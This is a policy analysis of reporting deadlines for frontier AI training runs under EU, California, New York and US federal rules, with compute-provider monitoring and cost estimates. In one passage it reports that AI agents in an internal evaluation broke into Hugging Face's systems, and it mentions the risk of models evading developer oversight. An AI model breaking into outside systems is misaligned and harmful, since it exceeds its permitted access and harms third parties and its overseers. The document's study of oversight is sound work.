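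Real clusters do not run at a constant speed. Chips fail, developers add new ones, and reinforcement learning may use the hardware less efficiently than pre-training. Speed changes affect the length of notice only if they happen after the run crosses the threshold. If reinforcement learning takes the last quarter of the illustrative run's compute and runs at half the speed, the run lasts about 110 days. The regulator then gets 51 days of notice without a delay, instead of 29. If the developer instead doubles the number of chips right after the crossing, the notice falls to about 15 days.

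### Weighing the trigger

The main advantage of a crossing report is that it is based on something that has already happened. A developer can argue for months about whether it had a plan, but its training records show how many tokens the model had processed by a given date. Investigators can use those records to work out later when the run crossed the threshold, and a compute provider may be able to check the date roughly. The developer can also tell the regulator more than it could at the planning stage, because it knows the cluster's actual speed and can test intermediate versions of the model.

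Another advantage is that a developer that abandons a planned run, or stops below the threshold at 9 × 10^24 operations because the results are poor, never has to tell the government about it. This helps companies worried about leaks, and officials don't have to track runs that never took place.

A crossing can still be hard to date because the European Commission allows a 30% margin. If American regulators allowed the same margin at 10^26, the developer could record the illustrative run's crossing anywhere between about day 41 and day 76. A run that actually used 1.2 × 10^26 operations could be recorded as 9.2 × 10^25 and go unreported. Regulators could reasonably demand a smaller margin once training has begun, because the developer can then count tokens instead of predicting them.

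No public information yet shows how the Commission would handle a disputed compute count. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the AI Office sent on 29 August 2026. The requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data.

The more serious weakness is that regulators get the least notice of runs that barely cross the threshold. The details of the count also matter most for these runs, and developers are most likely to have forecast them below the threshold. How serious this is depends on where the threshold lies relative to the models that worry the regulator. With a threshold of 10^25, a model that ends at 1.1 × 10^25 is far smaller than the leading ones, and a late report about it may do little harm. The largest runs pass the same threshold in their first few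 percent, so on a slow cluster a report sent at the crossing gives almost as much notice as one sent on the first day.

Raising the threshold would weaken this advantage. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, which tens of models were expected to pass within months. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026. A higher threshold would exempt many smaller developers but would also delay reports about the larger runs still covered. Moving it to 10^26 would cut the notice for the illustrative run from 68 days to 15, if the two-week deadline stayed the same and the developer reported only at the crossing.

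Shortening the deadline would help and add little burden. A developer that is already monitoring its total could send the short EU notice within a day. For the run that stops at 1.1 × 10^26, a one-day deadline would bring the notice almost five days before the run ends instead of eight days after. On very fast clusters even one day can be too long, so legislators could add a second limit in operations. The report would then be due within a day or before the total exceeds the threshold by a tenth, whichever came first. At Stargate Abilene's full speed and a threshold of 10^26, that would be about nine hours after the crossing. A run could still stop before the report was due. To have warning of such a run, the regulator would need a report before the crossing, either about the plan or at some lower level of compute.

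## Reports due after a run is finished

A report filed after a run is finished gives a regulator no advance notice of the run, yet California, New York and the federal government all rely on information that developers provide when a model is ready or nearly ready for use. Developers don't have to forecast anything in such a report, but legislators still have to decide when a run counts as finished.

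Four dates are easy to confuse: the end of pre-training, the end of all training, the first use inside the company and the public release. Suppose the illustrative run starts on 1 May and uses a quarter of its compute for reinforcement learning. Pre-training then ends around 5 July and all training on 27 July. Suppose also that the developer's staff start using an intermediate version on 10 July, a few American partner companies get the finished model on 1 September, and everyone else, including customers in the EU, gets it on 1 October.

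None of the rules below uses the end of pre-training, which is sensible because later stages can greatly change a model's abilities. The end of all training better indicates when the final weights exist, but a developer can postpone it with one more round of fine-tuning, and a model that receives monthly updates never quite reaches it. First internal use matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public release is the easiest date for outsiders to check, which may be why legislators use it most.

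Release can come long after a model is ready. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, cites a statement by chief executive Dario Amodei that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If a report had been due at public release, officials would have learned about the model roughly four months late.

### State laws

*California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. A company can therefore take on a frontier developer's duties on the first day of a run, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has started.

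The main report comes much later. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the act, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A well-funded start-up below that revenue threshold could spend roughly $190 million on chip rental for the illustrative run and have to report only the basic facts.

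SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. In the example, the partners' access on 1 September would count as deployment if they use the model for their own work, so the report would be due a month before the public release. If the partners only test the model, the developer can wait until 1 October.

SB 53 also covers models that stay inside the company. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. These summaries are the only regular reports under SB 53 that can reach officials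 before deployment, but their timing isn't tied to when a model is finished or put into use. If the developer in the example begins internal use on 10 July and sends summaries at the end of each quarter, the next one arrives on 30 September, 82 days later. The summary covers only assessments the developer has made, and the act does not require a separate notice when a new model goes into internal use.

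New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to be close to California's SB 53 and, like it, ties its transparency report to deployment. The two laws' deadlines differ most clearly for safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow California in tying disclosure to deployment. None of the three seems to require a report simply because training has ended.

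### European documentation and model reports

In the EU, completion reports add to the earlier notice under Article 52. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of every general-purpose model, above or below the threshold, to keep technical documentation up to date. The documentation includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the developer trained and tested the model, how long training took and how much compute it used. Developers have to give the documentation to the AI Office only if the office asks for it.

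The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds dates for companies that sign it. They must complete the standard documentation form by the time they place the model on the EU market, and keep each version for ten years after that date. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

For models with systemic risk, the code also requires developers to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report without being asked. The report describes the model, the developer's assessment of its risks, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days after the model goes on the market, as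 long as the developer sends an interim version without delay.

A developer should give the AI Office any update to its report within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models on the EU market, the developer normally has to provide an update at least every six months. Regular updates suit models that keep changing after release, because a report on the first version would soon be out of date.

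The code sets a much earlier deadline for one document, the signatory's general framework for managing systemic risk. The signatory must settle it within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. If the developer in the example sent its notice on 15 March, it would need the framework by 12 April, before training began. The AI Office would then know how the developer intended to manage the risks, but the assessment of this model would come months later.

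### The voluntary federal review

The voluntary federal review rests on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. Section 3 told several departments to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework that lets developers do the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
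- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners;
- choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*, Trump had walked away from a draft in May that allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, adds that some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

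The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence rather than on compute. These tests need a working model, so the review naturally falls near the end of training or after it. A developer can ask for a determination during development, which could involve the government sooner, but it doesn't have to. The order also bars using this section to require a licence or any other permission to develop or release a model. A developer can withhold access without breaking the order, and if it gives access, it can still release the model when the 30 days are over.

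In the example, the government's access would start on 2 August at the earliest. By then the developer's staff would have been using the model for more than three weeks.

| Report or review | What sets the date | Date in the example | Days after training ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review (voluntary) | planned release to partners | from 2 August | 6 |
| SB 53 transparency report | first deployment to a third party | 1 September | 36 |
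| SB 53 internal-use summary | developer's quarterly schedule | 30 September | 65 |
| EU model report | placing on the EU market | 1 October | 66 |
| EU model report, with extension | 15 business days after that | about 22 October | about 87 |

Faster chips shorten the notice from a crossing report but not these gaps, which depend on the developer's release plans. A developer that tested its model for six months would push most of these dates back by months. Awkwardly, the most careful developers would then send their release-based reports latest.

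### What waiting gains and loses

The best argument for waiting is that the developer knows more by then and can report the compute it actually used instead of an estimate that may be off by 30%. This removes forecasting error, though disputes about discarded samples or synthetic data remain. The American rules make little use of this advantage. SB 53's transparency report doesn't have to include the compute figure, and the June 2026 order doesn't mention one. Of the documents in this section, only the EU's technical documentation clearly has to include it.

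Test results matter more, because after training outside evaluators can examine the version that people will use instead of a forecast or an intermediate version. Testing takes time, so a report due on 27 July would contain fewer results than one due on 1 October. A short notice when training ends, followed by test results before release, would avoid the choice between the two dates.

With completion reports, as with crossing reports, officials don't have to process paperwork for plans that developers abandon. But if the rule depends on release, it misses models that a developer finishes and keeps to itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. During such a pause, the company's researchers can use a finished model without any release-based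 report falling due.

The main drawback of reporting after completion is that the weights already exist. Someone can steal them, and the developer's staff may have been working with the model for weeks. Some safeguards, such as security, have to be in place before then. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better. A regulator could only request the same precaution if it knew about the run before it started. By the time of a completion report, the developer has also paid for the run and probably promised the model to customers, so it has much stronger reasons to resist any change.

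### Holding periods

Restricting what the developer may do with the model for some time after a completion report can make the report more useful, because the regulator then has a chance to examine the model before the riskiest uses begin.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a rule of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The worry is that each new model speeds up work on the next, until development moves too fast for people to supervise. A waiting period would interrupt this cycle by preventing the developer from immediately using a new model to work on its successors.

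Amodei suggests an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend it, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. Amodei also wants developers to assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, instead of waiting for release.

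Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that the period starts when training of an advanced model is complete. During those 14 days, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for alignment, security and safety work. The company presents this as an experiment and may lengthen the period. For the illustrative run, a 14-day wait would end on 10 August, a 60-day wait on 25 September and a 90-day wait on 25 October.

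Reuters attributes the difference between what Anthropic does and what Amodei recommends to pressure from investors and competitors. This is consistent with Amodei's statement in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, but a legal minimum wait would also delay its American rivals.

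How much difference a wait makes is uncertain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

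These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording, "significantly greater capabilities", would probably let a developer make many small improvements without waiting. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

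A reporting deadline is harder to enforce than to set. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research. A tool that finds errors in training code, for instance, could serve both. The post also argues that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's dates. That is a fair point about the public, but Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. Evaluators working inside the company could look at training records and at what staff use the model for, if they are given enough access.

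Legislators would need to choose the start of the wait carefully too. A wait that begins when training ends should also cover intermediate versions, or researchers could use one from 10 July and lose very little when the final version becomes off-limits on 27 July. Legislators could also start the wait when the regulator receives the completion report. Under a 14-day rule, a developer that reported on 27 July could use the model for capability research after 10 August, while one that reported two weeks late would have to wait until 24 August. Developers would have a good reason to report promptly because they would lose a day of use for each day they delayed.

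## What compute providers must monitor and what it costs

To check a developer's report, officials need records that the developer did not write. When the developer rents its chips, the compute provider already has some. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers often collect usage data to bill customers, improve their services and comply with other laws. How much more they would have to collect depends on when the developer's report is due.

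### Records for each trigger

To check a planning report, officials need the rental contract and a statement from the customer. The contract lists the number and type of chips and the rental dates. The statement has to cover what a contract normally leaves out: whether the customer will train one model or several, how much compute it expects to use, and how much compute was used to train any weights it will reuse. The provider collects the statement before the booking starts and asks for a new one if the customer books much more capacity. The provider doesn't have to monitor the chips. It should keep both documents until officials have compared the forecast with the finished run, which means almost five months for a contract signed on 1 March and a run that ends on 27 July.

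A crossing report requires a running count of each customer's chip-hours. Monthly invoices are too slow, because the illustrative cluster has about 29 days left in its run when it passes 10^26 operations, and the next invoice could arrive after the run has ended. A daily count would be at most one day late, during which the cluster would perform up to another 1.7 × 10^24 operations. A cluster the size of Stargate Abilene would need an hourly count, because it would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a day, more than twice the EU threshold.

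The provider also has to combine all the accounts that one company controls, or a customer could stay below the threshold by booking through subsidiaries. If a customer splits a run across several providers, none of them can see the whole run. Because the EU counts a developer's later training of a model towards that model's total compute, the provider may have to keep the total for years, but it can discard the details used to calculate it.

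With completion reports, nobody has to track compute during the run, but the provider has to be able to reconstruct the total afterwards. If the illustrative run starts on 1 May and the full EU model report arrives on 22 October, the first usage records are 174 days old when the report arrives. A provider that kept records for only three months would have lost those for all but the last few days of the run.

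Storage costs depend on how detailed the records are. Recording one reading per chip per minute would produce 72 million readings a day and about 6.3 billion over the run, while daily totals would fill 88 lines. The totals are enough to check chip-hours, but the provider needs finer data to tell training from inference. Legislators could require the provider to keep the totals for several years and the detailed readings for a few months.

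Keeping identity records on every customer is a different kind of duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for cloud companies, would have required names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach the account. For corporate customers, it would also have required the names of beneficial owners, meaning people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it.

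Identity records show who a customer is but not whether it is training anything. The number of records also grows with the number of customers, most of whom could never afford a large run. But a running count of each customer's compute use is of little use if one company can open ten accounts under ten names, so careful identity checks matter most for the few customers who rent chips by the thousand.

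| Purpose | What the provider collects | How often | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking planning reports | contract and customer's statement | at booking and after large changes | until officials have compared the forecast with the run |
| Checking crossing reports | running total of chip-hours per customer | daily, or hourly on very fast clusters | as long as the customer may train the model further |
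| Checking completion reports | stored usage records | automatically, for use on request | at least several months after release |
| Identifying every customer | identity, ownership, payment and contact details | at sign-up, with periodic checks | two years after the account is closed or last used |

Only the two-year period comes from a proposed rule. The others follow from what officials would use the records for.

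### A screen that needs only billing data

A provider can rule out most customers without asking them anything. At its 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, one H100 performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The minimum for 10^26 operations is therefore

10^26 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million H100-hours.

At full speed, 10^26 16-bit operations take about 28 million H100-hours. No real run keeps its chips at full speed, and at 40% utilisation the same work takes about 70 million H100-hours. The minimum is still useful because the provider can apply it without guessing the utilisation. If it has billed a customer for less than 28 million H100-hours, or about $51 million at $1.80 an hour, the customer cannot have performed 10^26 16-bit operations on those chips. The minimum for 10^25 operations is 2.8 million H100-hours, or about $5 million.

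The illustrative customer uses 1.2 million H100-hours a day, so it passes the minimum on about day 23 and the real threshold on about day 58. During the five weeks in between, the provider can neither rule out a crossing nor confirm one. It can, however, calculate how efficient the customer would have to be:

| Day | H100-hours billed | Utilisation needed to reach 10^26, 16-bit | Utilisation needed, 8-bit | Operations performed (16-bit, 40%) |
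|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 million | impossible | 98% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 24 | 28.8 million | 98% | 49% | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 40 | 48.0 million | 59% | 29% | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| 47 | 56.4 million | 50% | 25% | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| 59 | 70.8 million | 40% | 20% | 1.0 × 10^26 |

If the customer trains in 16-bit, crossing the threshold by day 24 would require 100% utilisation, which is not achievable in practice. Crossing it by day 47 would require 50%, the figure in the European Commission's worked examples, so a provider could reasonably begin to suspect a crossing then. A regulator could set two requirements on this basis. At 28 million H100-hours, the provider would have to ask the customer what it is using the chips for. At 56 million, the provider would have to notify the regulator unless the customer had shown that its model was still below the threshold.

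Lower-precision arithmetic weakens the screen because it reduces the minimum number of chip-hours needed to reach 10^26, so the provider has to question more customers. At the H100's 8-bit speed, about twice its 16-bit speed, the minimum falls to about 14 million H100-hours, which the illustrative cluster uses in under 12 days. A customer that trained entirely in 8-bit at 40% of the higher peak would pass 10^26 on about day 29, a month earlier than the provider would expect from the 16-bit figures. The provider can't tell from an invoice which precision the customer used, so to be safe it has to assume the fastest format the chip supports. For a chip that ran 4-bit arithmetic at four times the H100's 16-bit speed, the minimum would be about 7 million hours.

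Two counting conventions can also each change the result by a factor of two. In its 2024 proposal for developers, the Commerce Department counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. For clusters, it measured peak speed without sparsity, a technique that lets chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Chip makers often advertise speeds with sparsity. A provider that used such a figure would set its minimum at half the right level.

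The screen covers only the operations that the customer runs on the provider's chips. If the customer starts from weights whose training already took 4 × 10^25 operations, it needs 6 × 10^25 more to reach the threshold. At full speed that takes about 17 million H100-hours, or 14 days on the illustrative cluster. The provider can't learn about the earlier training from its invoices, so it has to ask the customer for a statement even in a system based on counting.

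Serving a popular model can use as many chip-hours as training one. A customer running about 13,000 H100s for 90 days passes 28 million H100-hours, whether it is training or serving models. Over a full year, about 3,200 H100s are enough to pass that total. A shorter counting period produces fewer false alarms but can miss slow training runs. A customer with 12,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 244 days to reach 10^26 operations, but would use less than 26 million H100-hours in any 90-day period. A yearly total would catch this run, but the provider would have to question more customers who only serve models.

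Usage patterns can help the provider tell training from serving in these cases, but *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that research is still needed to make such methods hard to evade.

### The January 2024 cloud rule

The bureau's January 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies themselves report training runs. It covered American sellers of infrastructure as a service, meaning processing, storage or network capacity on which customers run their own software. It counted American resellers as providers, but not foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The proposal rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties.

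Providers would have had to report only foreign customers' runs. If an American company trained a model for itself, its provider would not have had to report the run, however large, though the separate proposal for developers would have covered the company. Providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so they would have had to collect basic details from everyone who applied for an account and then verify the identities of foreign applicants.

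The provider had to report any covered transaction it had "knowledge" of. As in the export-control regulations, knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, which officials could infer if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A provider that rented out 50,000 chips and deliberately did not ask how they were used would therefore have taken a legal risk.

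The definition covered any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Proposed transactions also counted. Read literally, the definition included a foreign company's booking of 50,000 H100s for 90 days to serve a chatbot, because the same chips could train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Under that reading, providers would have had to report almost every very large foreign booking.

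The proposal's four examples suggest a narrower reading, since in each of them the provider knows or has reason to believe something about the model:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's chips, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
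- An American company trains a model for a foreign customer. The model is outside the rule at first, but changes during training bring it within the rule.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment housed in somebody else's building. The company that does the training has to report, not the owner of the building.

In the first example, the signed agreement is enough to require a report, so the provider would report before any chip starts running. The third example resembles an unexpected threshold crossing, except that the company learns of the change because it is doing the training itself. A provider that only rents out chips would often not find out until the customer booked more time.

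The provider had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. If a foreign developer signed for the illustrative run on 1 March, the report would have been due by 16 March, 133 days before the run ended. If the developer rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller had 15 days to tell the provider, and the provider had to report within 30 days of the transaction. The deadline would then have been 31 March, 118 days before the run ended.

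An unplanned extension would have left much less time. Suppose the customer expected to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations but, when it reached that point on about day 47, decided to continue to 1.1 × 10^26. If the provider learned of the decision at once, its report would have been due on about day 62, less than three days before the run ended.

The provider had to give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates and the type of chip. It also had to describe how the trained weights would be protected and list any serious security incidents from the previous four years. Most of this information would have had to come from the customer, since a provider doesn't normally know how its customers protect their weights. The European Commission asks for much less at this stage, and it asks the developers themselves.

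The proposal did not prescribe a method for finding covered runs, but providers had to send the bureau a form describing their detection tools and update it every year. A chip-hour count could have been one of these tools. A provider with an approved programme against abuse of its services could get an exemption from the identity requirements, but still had to report training runs.

The bureau did not put a compute figure in the proposed text. It planned to publish the technical conditions separately and said they might include the compute used in pre-training. Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations was the obvious starting point.

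### Status and newer federal rules

The rule never got past the proposal stage, as far as public records show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction to collect training reports from cloud companies. The identity checks also rest on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so a future rule could revive them more easily than the training reports.

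The newer federal measure is the export rule of November 2026 described by Jones Day, which requires a licence for remote access to significant computing power. A provider that needs a licence must find out about the customer before giving access. The rule requires permission only for certain access, so it doesn't give the government a general record of training runs, and it doesn't cover ordinary domestic customers. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had withdrawn a draft rule on exports of the chips themselves earlier in the year.

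### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered domestic customers as well. It would have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, the bill's term for the large models it regulated. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, operators would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to use the cluster to train such a model. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, listed collecting basic administrative information among the duties in a July 2024 version of the bill.

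The bill therefore combined a compute test with a question about intent. The compute test would have excluded small customers, and the question would have separated training from other heavy use. But an operator can't apply the compute test without assuming a level of utilisation. A customer that books 50,000 H100s for 30 days gets 36 million H100-hours and could reach 10^26 16-bit operations only at 78% utilisation. A cautious operator that assumed utilisation at least that high would have questioned this customer, while one that assumed 40% would not have.

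The operator would have had to assess the customer's intent but would not have had to report it to the state automatically. The Attorney General could have asked for records of the operator's actions. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. Shutting down resources is a much heavier responsibility than keeping a count, because a mistaken shutdown could waste days of a customer's work.

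AGORA's entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists the bill as defunct. SB 53, which California adopted the following year, places its reporting duties on developers.

### What the agencies expected it to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the cloud rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, at a total cost of $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about resellers. The lower estimate covers a core group of cloud companies. The upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the United States, although the bureau thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

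The breakdown is more useful than the total. These figures spread one-time costs over ten years at a 7% discount rate, which makes the lower total slightly higher:

| Annual cost to all providers | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and verifying new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the identity programme | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certificates | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
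| Handling reports from resellers and on training runs | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Learning the rule, setting up and instructing resellers | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

Reports account for about 9% of the cost in both estimates, including reseller paperwork unrelated to training. Nearly all the rest pays for the identity programme. Legislators who only want to know about large training runs could therefore avoid most of the expense by limiting identity checks to customers who book enough chips for such a run.

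A single provider with foreign resellers would spend between about $18,000 and $97,000 a year under the bureau's assumptions. These figures may be too low for the largest companies. The bureau assumed that each new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39, and that each firm would open at most 1,000 new accounts a year. A cloud company that opened a million foreign accounts would spend $39 million at that rate, although it would presumably automate much of the work.

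The bureau also allowed an average of 20 minutes for each report on a training run. This seems optimistic, since the report had to include security policies and four years of incidents that the provider would first have to get from the customer. But even ten hours per report would cost the provider only $1,180 at the bureau's hourly rate for managers, which is trivial compared with a rental bill of $190 million.

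The bureau estimated its own review costs at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, two staff per notification, ten hours each and $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to about $1.02 million. That is still small, but an agency that expected to examine reports closely would need people with more technical knowledge than this budget suggests.

The Federal Register estimates that the developer rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies are above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or eight working weeks. At the cloud rule's rate of $157 an hour for lawyers, that is about $52,000 per company. Most of the time would probably go into answering the bureau's questions, because the quarterly notices were only emails.

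### Comments on frequency and design

The bureau defended its quarterly schedule for developers as timely but invited suggestions for other schedules. The seven quarterly confirmations after a declared run would have been little work for a company, but they would have given officials little information. Notices sent only for new runs and important changes would be fewer and arrive sooner. However, companies would have to judge which changes are important, whereas a quarterly schedule has fixed dates, such as 15 April, that are easy to remember.

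Comments on the cloud rule focused on who would have to comply and whether the checks would work. The bureau had consulted on identity checks in 2021 and received 21 comments. Many supported record-keeping, and most that discussed costs expected them to be substantial. Some thought malicious customers would get around the checks. Others feared that the threat of restrictions on foreign customers would drive business to foreign cloud companies.

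The technology-policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered customer identification an important step. They advised the bureau to explain the AI monitoring provisions more clearly and to delay them until allies had agreed to matching rules.

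Their advice makes sense for foreign customers, who can often choose a provider in another country. If only American providers ask about training plans, the customers with the most to hide have a reason to leave. But while the government waits for allies, it learns nothing about foreign runs on American chips. Requiring a short statement only for very large bookings would probably drive away fewer customers than a full identity programme.

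### How many models would pass the thresholds

The burden also depends on how many training runs exceed the threshold. In September 2024, the Commerce Department believed that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It expected more companies to reach that level over the next few years, but thought that changes to the threshold might limit how many had to report. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations within months.

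Cost is becoming less of a barrier. At 40% utilisation and $1.80 per H100-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $13 million and 10^26 about $126 million. Many companies can afford the first amount, but the second still requires a very large budget. Physical capacity would allow far more runs than developers are likely to carry out. If Stargate Abilene only trained models, at 40% utilisation, it could complete at most about 95 runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or about 950 of 10^25.

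Short notices would remain manageable even if providers had to file considerably more of them. If 100 reports took providers ten hours each, the total would be 1,000 hours. If two officials each spent ten hours on every report, the government would need another 2,000 hours, or about one full-time employee. Detailed questions would take much more time. If 100 companies each spent 333 hours a year on them, the total would be 33,300 hours, so a regulator would do well to reserve such questions for runs that look unusual or especially large.

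### Who bears the costs

Providers would pay for the counting system and the staff who contact customers, and they would bear the legal risk of missing a run. A daily total is cheap because it reuses invoices, while classifying workloads or preparing for shutdowns costs more. A provider would probably lose the most money if a large customer left for a competitor that asks fewer questions. A duty that applies to all providers reduces this risk within one country.

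When a company trains on its own chips, it both counts the compute used and files the developer's report, so the regulator spends less on paperwork but doesn't get an independent record. Outside inspectors could provide one, at an additional cost. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that an AI company should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal.

For customers above the threshold, confidentiality is a bigger concern than staff time. Some providers also build AI models, so a developer that tells its provider the size and dates of a planned run may be informing a rival. The provider needs to know the number of chips and the dates to fulfil the contract, but it doesn't need to know the expected total compute or how the customer will protect its weights. It would be better for the customer to send that information directly to the regulator, and for the provider to report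 only the booking and the chip-hours.

The choice of method matters most to customers who never come near the threshold. Under a chip-hour screen, they have nothing to do. A customer running 1,000 H100s continuously would take more than three years to reach 28 million hours, and one with eight chips would take about four centuries. An identity programme applies to them from their first day. A foreign student who rents eight H100s for a weekend uses 384 chip-hours, worth about $690 at $1.80 an hour. The bureau estimates that checking the student's identity costs $39, almost 6% of the rental price, and the provider would keep the student's personal details for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

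## What a regulator can still do at each point

A report gives officials time to act but does not by itself stop anything. If the developer will not cooperate, officials also need a legal power. Early reports give them time before a model's release, but most of the powers that exist in December 2026 apply after release.

| Stage | Action | Can the European Commission require it? | Can the US government require it? |
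|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Give details of the plan | arguably, under Article 91 | not under any rule now in force |
| Before training | Secure the cluster and the weights | only from the threshold crossing | no |
| Before training | Postpone or cancel the run | no | no |
| During training | Let outsiders test intermediate versions | arguably, under Article 92 | no, only by agreement |
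| During training | Pause the run | no express power | no |
| After training | Protect the weights better | yes | no general power |
| After training | Delay use inside the company | arguably, under Article 93 | no general power |
| After training | Restrict or withdraw release | yes, under Article 93 | through export licences, on disputed legal grounds |

"Arguably" marks powers that the wording of the AI Act could support but that nobody appears to have tested.

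### Before training starts

Officials who hear about a run before it starts can ask for things that are hard to add later, such as an isolated cluster, limits on who can access the weights and agreed dates for testing. If the developer of the illustrative run handed over a version after every 5 × 10^25 operations, testers would get one on about day 29, another on about day 58 and the final model on about day 88, so they could book staff and equipment in advance.

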